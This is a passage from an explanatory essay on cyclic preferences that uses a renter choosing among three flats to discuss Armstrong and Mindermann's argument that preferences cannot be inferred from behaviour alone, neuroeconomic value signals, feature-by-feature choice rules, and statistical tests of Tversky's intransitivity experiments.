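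Some of these mechanisms aren't psychological. In Guala's example, three members of a hiring committee vote on each pair of candidates, and their majority decisions form the same kind of cycle as the choices of a car buyer who goes by the majority of features. Suppose "the renter" on the lease is three flatmates, who care about commute, light and quiet respectively and vote on each pair of flats. An observer who saw only their decisions would record the familiar cycle. An adviser could help a single renter by presenting the flats differently, but would have to persuade the flatmates to change their voting rule. Hausman accepts Guala's point that committees, animals and robots can have preferences, and now limits his account to human preferences.

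Guala's account also lets observers tell a preference from mere behaviour, because a habit that continued unchanged whatever its drawbacks would not count as a preference. Tony might eat elsewhere if his favourite restaurant raised its prices by five dollars, and hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. An observer could likewise raise the rent of flat A a little at a time and see when the renter stops choosing it over B. This would show whether there is a preference to describe, but not whether it is a good guide to what the renter wants.

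### Three explanations that fit the cycle equally well

The friend with the lease needs to know which of the renter's choices to respect. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't settle this. The result concerns AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them, but it applies to any observer.

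Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. A reward function *R* represents what the person wants by giving a number to each thing they could do in each situation. A planner *p* turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to work out both parts from it, which is rather like working out two numbers from their product alone.

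Here are three ways to divide the renter, all of which produce exactly the choices we know about:

| Explanation | Values of A, B and C | How the planner chooses | Mistakes | Best flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered values with one error | 3, 2, 1 | Takes the higher value, except between C and A | C over A | A |
| Reversed values with an opposite planner | −3, −2, −1 | Takes the lower value, except between C and A | A over B, B over C | C |
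| No values | 0, 0, 0 | Takes A, then B, then C, whatever the values are | None | None |

If the renter's values are reversed, taking C over A was their only correct choice. If they have no values, none of their choices can be a mistake, and the friend can sign for any flat without going against the renter's values.

More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner outputs the behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the renter for longer wouldn't identify the renter's reward function, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, including what the renter would say if the friend phoned to ask.

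This ignorance can lead to large losses, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by "regret", the difference between the best result someone could have got and the result they did get. They apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an ignorant helper does, there is a possible reward function for which the regret is at least half of the worst possible. Suppose there are only two flats, one worth 1 to the renter and the other worth −1, and the friend doesn't know which is which. Signing for the wrong one means a regret of 2. If the friend tosses a coin, the expected regret is 1, and no other method can guarantee less.

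An obvious response is to assume that people are roughly rational. Many methods for learning rewards assume that people make random errors, with the chance of choosing an option proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If the flats have values *a*, *b* and *c*, the probability of the renter's cycle is

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*a*−*b*)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*b*−*c*)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*c*−*a*)</sup>).

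The three differences always add up to zero, so making one choice more likely makes another less likely. The product is largest, at 1 in 8, when all three flats have the same value, so the method would represent the renter as indifferent. It would give the same result for a renter who went through the cycle ten times in a row, although someone tossing coins would do that less than once in a billion attempts. Armstrong and Mindermann note that methods designed only for random mistakes can give wrong results when mistakes are repeated.

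A weaker assumption is that the renter makes as few mistakes as possible. This rules out the reversed values in the table, which imply two mistakes. But any one of the three choices could be the only mistake, and each possibility gives a ranking with a different flat on top.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are very short. Adding "and all values are zero" to a program that already reproduces the renter's behaviour takes only a few more symbols. A sensible explanation seems to need much more detail, such as how strongly an arbitrary number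 affects what people pay for chocolate and why the effect is smaller for wine.

One critic agreed that the absurd explanations are short but did not accept that the sensible one is longer. The shortest program for everything a person does might work by first writing down what they want and how they pursue it. The absurd explanations would then have to include the sensible one, so they would be slightly longer. Armstrong replied that the sensible explanation also has to specify how biased the person is in each situation, so it must be longer unless there is a simple way to calculate this from behaviour, and nobody has found one. The critic thought this assumed what Armstrong needed to prove. The critic has a point, and the paper presents this part of the argument only as a conjecture.

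The problem of reversed values is harder to solve. Whatever the sensible explanation is, putting a minus sign in front of its reward function and another in front of its planner gives an explanation of nearly the same length that predicts the same behaviour. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a program's probability for each extra bit. If the two minus signs took three bits, the reversed explanation would be an eighth as likely as the original. If these were the only two explanations, the friend would have 1 chance in 9 of pursuing the exact opposite of what the renter wants.

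The critic answered that we could also add two cancelling minus signs to a theory in physics, and nobody thinks this makes Occam's razor useless there. But a physicist can use either version of the theory, because both make the same predictions. The two explanations of the renter also predict the same choices, but we would recommend flat A under one and flat C under the other.

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs, not learned from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. These assumptions aren't the same everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people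 disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

The assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose a letting agent wears the renter down until they sign for flat C. We could say that the renter now values C most and chose well, or that their values are unchanged and the agent pressured them into acting against those values. Both accounts fit the signature on the lease. Most of us would believe the second, but we would be relying on what we already think about pressure and how quickly people's values change.

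### Splitting the options until the cycle disappears

An observer can also explain the cycle without attributing any mistakes to the renter. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, together with a planner that always takes the highest reward. For the flats, the reward is 1 for choosing A over B, B over C, or C over A, and 0 for each reverse choice. These six rewards can't conflict because each applies to only one comparison. If the renter chose A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, the observer could add the day of the week to the description of each situation.

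Broome's objection to unlimited redescription applies here, since the same redescription would work for any behaviour. Splitting the options also makes the description much less useful. An ordinary ranking of ten flats needs ten numbers to predict the choice in all 45 pairs, while the finer description needs 90. If an eleventh flat comes up for rent, an observer with a ranking can find its place and predict the ten new choices, whereas an observer with the finer description would have to observe all ten.

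Some finer descriptions are more useful. In an example usually credited to Steve Omohundro, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and wastes a lot of money on taxis. Armstrong points out that these preferences would make sense for someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes spending weekends in San Jose. "San Francisco during working hours" is a better description than "San Francisco" because it correctly predicts when the person will be there.

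Usefulness for prediction is a different standard from Broome's, which allows us to split an option only if it would be rational to care about the difference. If the renter always finds flat A shabbier after seeing a marble hall, treating "A after a marble hall" as a separate option helps predict what they will do. Broome would probably reject the split, since the hall is in another building and changes nothing about living in A. A letting agent who only wants to predict the renter's choice can ignore Broome's standard, but the friend with the lease needs it to judge whether the renter has a reason to want A less. But the standard relies on a judgment about what is worth caring about, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

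### Letting the person decide what counts as inconsistent

Armstrong proposes drawing as much of this judgment as possible from the person. He thinks we can't use consistency to discover someone's true preferences, because we can't tell what is inconsistent until we have decided which preferences are the true ones. We make that decision with the help of meta-preferences, the person's preferences about their own preferences.

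Suppose someone seeks out company on some days and avoids it on others. We could treat this as an error and decide that they either like company or don't. We could accept it as a preference for a certain average amount of company each week. Or we could see company as a means to something else, such as feeling connected, which television or a drug might provide more efficiently. Armstrong thinks each approach goes wrong if we apply it to everything. Treating every fluctuation as an error would leave people with almost no preferences, and accepting every fluctuation would count each passing mood as a considered wish. Treating everything as a means would leave people with preferences only for a few simple feelings that a machine could supply.

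The person's own view of the fluctuation can help us choose. Armstrong's favourite film depends on his mood. He wants to keep his changes of mood, although he would like more control over them and would get rid of some very bad moods. So his changing taste in films is mostly not a fault to correct. The renter might say that they wish the marble hall hadn't influenced them, in which case choosing C over A was a mistake. Or they might say that they enjoy being drawn to different flats on different days and would happily move every year.

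This is a sensible way to treat people, but the original problem remains. The renter's answer about the marble hall is more behaviour, and a planner that does the opposite of what the renter wants could have produced it. We have to assume that people don't generally state the opposite of what they prefer. Almost everyone would grant that, but it is harder to assume that the statements are stable. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the order of questions can affect how people judge their own values, so the renter might disown the choice of C one day and defend it another. Meta-preferences can also form cycles, and Armstrong accepts that human preferences are badly underdefined.

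We could also look at how a person reaches a choice, as well as what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in, which fits two opposite wants. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want him to win, because she is attracted to him and hopes to flatter him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has those cards.

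If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if it was below half. But we could learn what Alice wants from the code only if the part labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning. A brain has no labels, so we would have to work out what each part represents.

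Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of someone's brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no unless we also had a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the model. Armstrong replied only that he was about to publish a post on that question. The critic of the simplicity argument expects a similar difficulty. A good theory of the brain may describe many interacting parts that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function, and people would then have to argue about which parts deserve respect and which only get in the way.

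## The view that preference is a physical process in the brain

Many neuroscientists who study choice would start with the kind of brain model that Byrnes asked Armstrong about. In their view, the renter prefers A to B if some physical process in the renter's brain reliably leads them to choose A over B. To find out where the incoherence lies, we then have to learn how that process works. The brain may hold a value for each flat and sometimes misread it, or it may choose without such values.

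### A value for each option

Neuroeconomists, who study what the brain does during economic choices, mostly assume that the brain converts each option into a quantity on a single scale and compares the quantities. They call this scale a common currency because it would let the brain compare things as different as apples and oranges, or light and rent.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from monkeys choosing between amounts of juice. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) describes how Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. If a monkey takes one unit of grape juice over three of apple juice half the time, it seems to value grape juice three times as much. Certain neurons fired at about the same rate whether the monkey took the one unit of grape or the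 three of apple, and at the same rate for six units of apple as for two of grape. When the researchers added a third juice, the neurons' response to a given juice did not depend on which of the other two was the alternative.

Padoa-Schioppa thinks these neurons could make preferences transitive. Muñoz showed that fixed values guarantee transitivity only if they can also be ordered like numbers, and a firing rate meets both conditions. If flat A produces a higher firing rate than B, and B a higher rate than C, then A produces a higher rate than C. A renter who always took the flat that produced the higher firing rate could not choose in a cycle. But the monkeys' preferences were transitive, so these recordings can't show what such neurons do in an animal that chooses in a cycle.

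Real signals are noisy, so many models add a process that accumulates evidence. When the renter compares A with B, the brain keeps a running total that starts at zero. At each moment it adds the difference between the two value signals, plus random noise. The renter takes A if the total reaches an upper limit and B if it reaches a lower one. When the two flats have similar values, the total drifts slowly, so the renter takes longer and makes more mistakes. People do take longer over close choices, even trivial ones. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, mention the time some shoppers spend choosing between brands of tuna.

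If the two limits are equally far from zero, the chance of choosing A over B is

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*k*(*a*−*b*)</sup>),

where *a* and *b* are the flats' values, and *k* is larger when the limits are further away or the noise is weaker. Many methods for learning rewards use the same formula for random errors. Suppose the flats are worth 3, 2 and 1, and *k* is 1. The renter will choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. The best flat beats the worst one more reliably than it beats its neighbour.

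Noise will still produce a cycle now and then. With these numbers, the renter has about a 6% chance of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, and the same chance of the reverse cycle. The two chances are equal whatever the flats are worth, because the odds of the three choices, *e*<sup>*k*(*a*−*b*)</sup>, *e*<sup>*k*(*b*−*c*)</sup> and *e*<sup>*k*(*c*−*a*)</sup>, multiply to 1. But May's 17 students with cyclic preferences all had the same cycle. If each had been equally likely to have either cycle, the chance of that would have been 1 in 65,536, so this kind of noise, added to fixed values, can't plausibly explain their preferences.

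### Signals that depend on the alternatives

Value signals often change with the alternatives. Hayden and Niv describe a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz in which neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv say that most later studies also found this dependence, although the signals in Padoa-Schioppa's studies were more stable.

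One explanation is that neurons can fire only so fast, so the brain has to fit its signals to whatever is on offer. In a model called divisive normalisation, it divides the value of each option by the total value of all of them. If three flats are available, the signal for A is

*R*(A) = *K* × *a*/(σ + *a* + *b* + *c*),

where *K* sets the highest possible firing rate and σ is a constant that stops the signal from reaching that maximum. Suppose *K* is 100, σ is 2, and flats A and B are worth 10 and 8. When only these two are available, their signals are 50 and 40. Adding flat C, worth 5, lowers them to 40 and 32. The gap between A and B has shrunk from 10 to 8, although neither flat has changed. If each signal varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5, A's signal will be higher than B's 92% of the time without C, but only 87% of the time with it. So a flat that the renter would hardly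 ever take can make them worse at choosing between the other two.

But divisive normalisation can't explain the renter's cycle. In any one comparison, the brain divides both values by the same total, so the more valuable flat always has the stronger signal. A value signal can therefore depend on the alternatives and still lead to transitive choices.

### Comparing one feature at a time

The brain could also compare flats without first giving each one a value. Suppose flats A, B and C rent for $1,000, $950 and $900 a month and are 20, 30 and 40 minutes from work. To choose between two flats, a renter first compares the rents and takes the cheaper flat if the gap is more than $50. Otherwise they take the one with the shorter commute.

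| Comparison | Rent | Commute | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $50 apart, so the renter ignores it | A is 10 minutes shorter | A |
| B and C | $50 apart, so the renter ignores it | B is 10 minutes shorter | B |
| C and A | C is $100 cheaper | The renter doesn't consider it | C |

The renter's brain needs only the rule to produce the familiar cycle. The renter makes no error about any flat, and the brain stores no ranking for the choices to contradict. Handfield's "more ertnog than" works the same way.

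In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) showed that people can make predictable intransitive choices under the right conditions, and connected these choices to how people process the options. *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) compares two such explanations. One is that people follow a rule like the renter's, which psychologists call a lexicographic semiorder. The other is that people weigh the difference in each feature and add up the results, so a big enough advantage in one feature can make up for a disadvantage in another.

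Comparing features one at a time doesn't always lead to cycles. Suppose the renter values every minute saved at $6 a month. Ten minutes are worth $60, which is more than the $50 they cost, so the renter takes A over B and B over C. Twenty minutes are worth $120, so the renter also takes A over C. At $4 a minute, all three choices reverse, and the ranking is C, B, A. In both cases the renter makes the same choices as someone who works out a total for each flat. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) calls a single scale mathematically necessary for consistent choices. Consistent choices must fit some scale, but the brain can produce them without assigning any flat a value on it.

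The $50 threshold causes the cycle. The renter pays $5 for each minute saved when they take A over B and B over C, but refuses to pay that rate when they take C over A.

Hayden and Niv think people often choose flats by comparing their features. In laboratory studies where people uncover information one piece at a time, they tend to look at one feature for all the options before moving on to the next feature. We might expect someone calculating a total value for each option to look at all the features of one option first. Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) also report evidence that choices can depend on comparisons of separate features, in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*.

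Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, suggest that people compare options feature by feature because they have no common scale for valuing the features. They imagine a university choosing between two researchers. The first has a citation score of 62 and a student rating for teaching of 4 out of 10, while the second has a citation score of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. Without an exchange rate between research and teaching, the university can only decide on one of the two features or count how many each candidate wins. As evidence that people lack such exchange rates, they cite a finding that what people pay for pain relief depends strongly on how much money they have available. This finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone with a single scale of value might also pay more when each dollar matters less to them.

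If cycles come from comparing options feature by feature, people should choose in cycles less often when it is easier to consider each option as a whole. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026), published in *Psychological Review*, tested this in three experiments, including a preregistered replication. Each display showed all the information for a choice. *Violations of choice transitivity depend on "within-attribute" vs. "within-alternative" processes* (2023), which appears to be an earlier version of the paper, reports that the participants were students and that the displays grouped the same information either by option or by feature. Students violated transitivity more often when the information was grouped by feature.

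The 2026 paper also turns two rules of thumb into models that predict how likely each choice is. These models explained the violations of transitivity that did occur. People varied widely, but their choices were transitive much more often when the display helped them combine the features of each option. The study used a strict statistical test so that random variation in people's answers would not count as a violation.

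This is good evidence that some cycles come from the way people process the options. If the renter's cycle came entirely from a conflict between their values, rearranging the same facts on a page shouldn't make much difference. An adviser could try putting everything about each of the three flats on its own card. This might remove the cycle, but it wouldn't prove that the new ranking was there all along, because the cards may lead the renter to use a different method of choosing.

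### Brain scans of people who choose in cycles

In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (2010), Kalenscher, Tobler and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose between gambles. Gamble A offered a 29% chance of $500. Each of the next four offered $25 less than the one before but a chance of winning 3 percentage points higher, so gamble E offered a 41% chance of $400. People saw every pair 20 times.

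One participant took A over B every time and B over C 80% of the time, but took A over C only 5% of the time. Kalenscher and colleagues classed 17 of the 27 people they analysed as intransitive, but when Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed the choices, models that allow cycles performed best for only seven people. The people Kalenscher's team classed as intransitive tended to take the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours on the list, and the better odds when the gambles were far apart. They ignored differences in odds until the gap was big enough, much as the renter does with rent. They could see the small gaps, since everyone picked the better gamble every time when two gambles differed only in their odds or only in their prizes.

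To look for these preferences in the brain, Kalenscher and colleagues measured how attractive each gamble was relative to each alternative, using the logarithm of the odds of choosing it. If someone takes B over C 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so B scores about 1.4 when the alternative is C. In parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex and in the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, activity rose with the score of the chosen gamble. On average, activity in these areas also formed a cycle. It was higher for the first gamble than the second and higher for the second than the third, but lower for the first than the third.

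Kalenscher and colleagues selected these areas because their activity followed the scores, which came from choices that already formed cycles. As they acknowledge, any area selected this way will show an intransitive pattern. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the brain's own values form a cycle, and we can't tell from it whether the activity caused the choices or merely accompanied them. In some areas near the middle of the prefrontal cortex that other studies link to value, activity fell as the scores rose, which Kalenscher and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

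Their other result is more informative. They estimated how much weight each person gave to prizes and to odds in each pair. Part of the insula, a region folded inside the brain, was more active when prizes got more weight, and the posterior cingulate cortex was more active when odds did. These areas didn't respond reliably when the gambles differed in just one feature and there was nothing to weigh, which suggests they weren't only registering the size of the gaps. This fits the idea that the brain changes how it weighs prizes and odds from one pair to the next, though the evidence is a correlation in 17 people.

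### Whether the brain uses values at all

Hayden and Niv go further and argue that most choices may involve no common currency. They accept that people have preferences and that the brain can calculate a value when it needs to, but they dispute the assumption that it normally does.

They argue in part that nobody can measure value separately from choice. Experimenters infer how much a monkey values a juice from how often the monkey takes it. Attention, habit and excitement also affect what the monkey takes, so brain activity related to any of these will look like a value signal. Researchers could reply that an option's value changes with what the animal has just seen or eaten. But if value can change whenever the choices do, it explains nothing that those recent events don't already explain.

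Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fire more as an option's value rises and some fire less, but most show no relation to value. Because many experiments use only a few options, a neuron might appear to encode value by chance. For example, a neuron that responds to the identity of three juices might happen to fire most for the monkey's favourite and least for its least favourite.

Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain often learns directly what to do, without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions earn an animal 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Under some learning methods, the animal will end up always taking the third action, so its tendencies to take the four actions will be 0, 0, 1 and 0. One cannot tell from these tendencies that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

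They cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned about two pairs of options, one that sometimes brought rewards and one that sometimes brought punishments. Later, people had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the punishing one, although it was clearly worth less. This makes sense if they had learned to favour one option in each pair and avoid the other. Likewise, the renter may have learned to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A as three separate habits, and habits learned separately need not fit a ranking.

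Padoa-Schioppa agrees that behaviour alone can't show that values are real. In an interview with Washington University in St. Louis about his later work, he also says that value signals in the brain don't prove that choices depend on them, since the signals could instead serve learning, attention or emotion. Ballesta and colleagues (2020) therefore stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex electrically and showed that its activity affects choices (*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*). *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes such findings as a long-sought validation of the idea of value.

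The stimulation experiments are strong evidence that the area does more than register choices made elsewhere, but they don't settle what it contributes. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals can make simple choices based on value without this area. They describe an alternative view, that it represents the structure of a task and helps predict what will happen, including how valuable the result will be. Results also differ on how much choices suffer when the area is damaged or switched off, according to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023).

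Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value, two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together should produce the same response as a single offer of 0.2 ml, even if the animal has never seen that combination. They knew of no experiment that had tested this. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (2019) comes fairly close. It reports that some neurons responded in the same way to different mixtures of two rewards when the animals liked the mixtures equally, which is hard to explain if those neurons only identified the rewards. Other neurons responded to only one of the two rewards.

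So the brain can probably combine several features into one value, at least for rewards that an animal has chosen between many times. Claiming that it does so for a renter comparing three unfamiliar flats is a much bigger step. Both sides could be right about different choices, and someone who has rented for years might combine the features into one value where a first-time renter uses a rule of thumb.

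### Values in the way people divide up their options

All these accounts take the options as given, but before comparing them, a person has to decide which differences between them to consider. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that this decision is part of valuing too.

In Aronowitz's main example, Masha grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. She sincerely rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy. Yet she still divides her days at sunset and, when she plans lunch, asks whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might eat something else. Aronowitz thinks Masha partly keeps her old values, because they survive in the way she divides up her options.

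Aronowitz argues that people's divisions don't only reflect values that lie elsewhere, because they also come from people's past, language and culture, and people don't rebuild them every time they change their minds. For example, French speakers watching a video tend to mark a new event when someone changes direction, whereas German speakers don't. A machine's divisions, by contrast, can be explained entirely by its goal. Suppose engineers building robots for hedge mazes first decide what each robot is for, then give it whatever picture of the maze suits the job. A robot that trims hedges needs to know how tall they are, while one that finds the exit may need only a floor plan.

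That example also shows a difficulty for the argument. Nobody would say that French speakers value turning corners, so some ways of dividing up the world involve no values. Aronowitz needs to explain what makes Masha's different. It presumably matters that her divisions once served a purpose she cared about, but they may only be left over from an old value.

In another example, Hamza always tries to choose what is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single panes with double panes and overlooks a visible coating, which he knows would protect birds much better. The usual explanation is that Hamza values birds but has thought badly about windows. Aronowitz says that if he consistently overlooks such things, he is ambivalent about birds. He could become consistent by paying more attention to them or by caring about them less. This seems right if he keeps overlooking birds after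 many reminders, but if one reminder is enough, it is simpler to say that he forgot.

Aronowitz's idea helps explain the $50 threshold. Suppose the renter sorts rents into fixed bands, takes the flat in the cheaper band, and uses the commute only to choose within a band. If one band runs from $900 to $949 and the next from $950 to $1,000, C is in the cheaper band and A and B are both in the other, so the ranking is C, A, B. If the first band runs from $900 to $950 instead, the ranking is B, C, A. Fixed bands always give a transitive ranking, but moving the boundary by a dollar changes which flat comes first. The cycle appears only when the renter judges separately for each pair whether the two rents are close enough to ignore. How the renter groups rents therefore affects both whether their preferences are coherent and which flat they favour, even though they might say they were only rounding.

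### How a person chooses and what they value

Researchers have traced one preference cycle to its mechanism. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) describes worms that preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The cycle came from effects within single sensory neurons, where one smell can alter the response to another, rather than from averaging over worms with different rankings. This explains the worms' choices very well, but we can't infer from it which smell would be best for a worm to follow.

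Finding the mechanism behind the renter's choices could rule out some of the earlier accounts. If the renter's brain gave each flat a stable value and a marble hall briefly disturbed one of them, Wentworth and Lorell's account would look right. If the brain used the $50 rule instead, an adviser would have no hidden ranking to uncover, and the renter would repeat the same cycle when asked to choose again. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't prevent us from finding the mechanism, because it concerns what we can learn from behaviour alone.

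Knowing the mechanism still wouldn't settle how to interpret the rule. One renter might ignore a $50 difference in monthly rent because she doesn't care about $50, while another might care about every dollar but ignore small gaps to save effort. Their brains could carry out the same steps whenever they compared two flats. We might tell them apart by pointing out that two gaps they ignored add up to one they didn't. The second renter would probably want to change an answer, while the first might not. Those reactions are brain processes too, so a complete enough model would include them, but we would still have to decide whether the reaction is better evidence of the renter's values than the original choice.

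Finding a value signal would raise a similar problem. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) treats reward signals as evidence, as Wentworth and Lorell do, and compares them to the signals from the eye that help us judge distance. A strong response to flat A isn't the same thing as valuing it, just as the signal from the eye isn't the distance.

Even with an exact description of the $50 rule, the friend with the lease would have difficulty choosing a flat, because the rule describes how the renter chooses between any two flats and the friend has to choose from three. If the friend applies the rule to two flats and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on which two come first. Starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B.

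## Whether people's choices are intransitive once noise is removed

The friend has trouble with the lease only if the renter would repeat the cycle. Someone who answers each question only once, as May's students did, can produce a cycle through a slip or a change of mood between questions. To rule this out, researchers ask each person about the same pairs many times. People rarely give the same answer every time, so the researchers must then decide whether a cycle in the totals reflects a cycle in the person's preferences.

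### Tversky's five gambles

Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment is the best-known evidence that it can. He used five gambles, whose prizes Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, convert into 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $28.00 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $26.60 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $25.20 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $23.80 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $22.40 |

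The average payout rises from about $8.17 for gamble a to $10.27 for gamble e. Participants saw the odds as slices of a wheel, and the slices for neighbouring gambles differed by only a twenty-fourth of the circle. Someone who ignores small differences in odds, much as the renter ignores small differences in rent, could choose among these gambles in a cycle.

Tversky gave 18 volunteers a screening task and kept the eight who seemed most likely to choose in cycles. Each of the eight saw every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this count, some of the eight had cyclic preferences, and he concluded that individuals can be intransitive.

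Before interpreting such a count, we have to check whether the cycles were larger than chance would produce. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky's statistical test was wrong for this kind of data. With the right test, only one of his violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article in the 20 years before their own article, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

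### Cycles from someone who always has a ranking

Tversky's count relies on weak stochastic transitivity, which we can write with P(AB) as the chance that the renter picks A over B:

if P(AB) ≥ ½ and P(BC) ≥ ½, then P(AC) ≥ ½.

A person can break this rule without ever having a cyclic preference. A renter who thinks about only one of commute, light and quiet at a time, each equally often, is an example:

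| The renter's ranking at the time | Picks A over B | Picks B over C | Picks C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of the time | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |

The renter chooses A over B with probability ⅔ and B over C with probability ⅔, but A over C with probability only ⅓, so the renter fails the test. Yet the renter's ranking is transitive at every moment. The cycle appears when choices are added up across the renter's moods, just as majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter's ranking is transitive.

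Regenwetter and colleagues tell a story about a student called Jim, who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places 90 times. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. Jim doubts her rationality until she explains that she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, and always picks whichever place is nearer.

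A second condition, the triangle inequality, allows for this kind of variation:

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

Since the renter must pick one flat, P(AC) is 1 − P(CA), so we can also write the condition as P(AB) + P(BC) + P(CA) ≤ 2. The table shows where the 2 comes from. Any transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in the cycle, so no mixture of transitive rankings can agree with more than two on average. The renter's total is ⅔ + ⅔ + ⅔, which is exactly 2, so the renter passes. Someone who always chose in the cycle would have a total of 3. (Applying the same rule to the reverse cycle shows that the total must also be at least 1.)

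Another adviser in the story, Bob's, picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. He easily satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, and Jim thinks of switching to him. But his total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce his choices. If he always went to the nearer place, he would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

Economists usually describe varying choices with a random utility model. Each flat has a fixed score *u*, some random noise ε changes the score on each occasion, and the renter picks A over B when

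*u*(A) + ε<sub>A</sub> > *u*(B) + ε<sub>B</sub>.

If the noise is equally likely to favour either flat by any given amount, a person chooses the higher-scoring flat at least half the time, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that, without that restriction, random utility models can produce exactly the same choices as mixtures of transitive rankings. A random utility model therefore fits the renter with three moods but not Bob's adviser.

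### How few people fail the triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality. Six of his eight participants violated it for at least one set of three gambles, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount, even though Tversky had picked all eight because they seemed prone to intransitive choices.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. Each student made 818 choices across three sets of gambles: the set in the table, a second set of money gambles with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Of the resulting 54 sets of answers, two failed the test significantly, about as many as we would expect by chance at the usual 5% threshold. They also reanalysed 107 sets of pooled answers from earlier studies, including May's, and only four failed significantly. They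 concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

We can't learn much from the totals alone or from a simple count of cycles. One student who passed the test perfectly produced 49 of 200 possible cycles, while a set of answers that failed it contained only 29. A student whose ranking keeps changing will produce many cycles when we combine answers from different moments.

The two failures are harder to dismiss than their number suggests, because the same student failed with both sets of money gambles at the 1% level. If failures were independent and due only to chance, the probability that any of the 18 students would fail both times would be less than 1 in 500. The student who did may well have had cyclic preferences.

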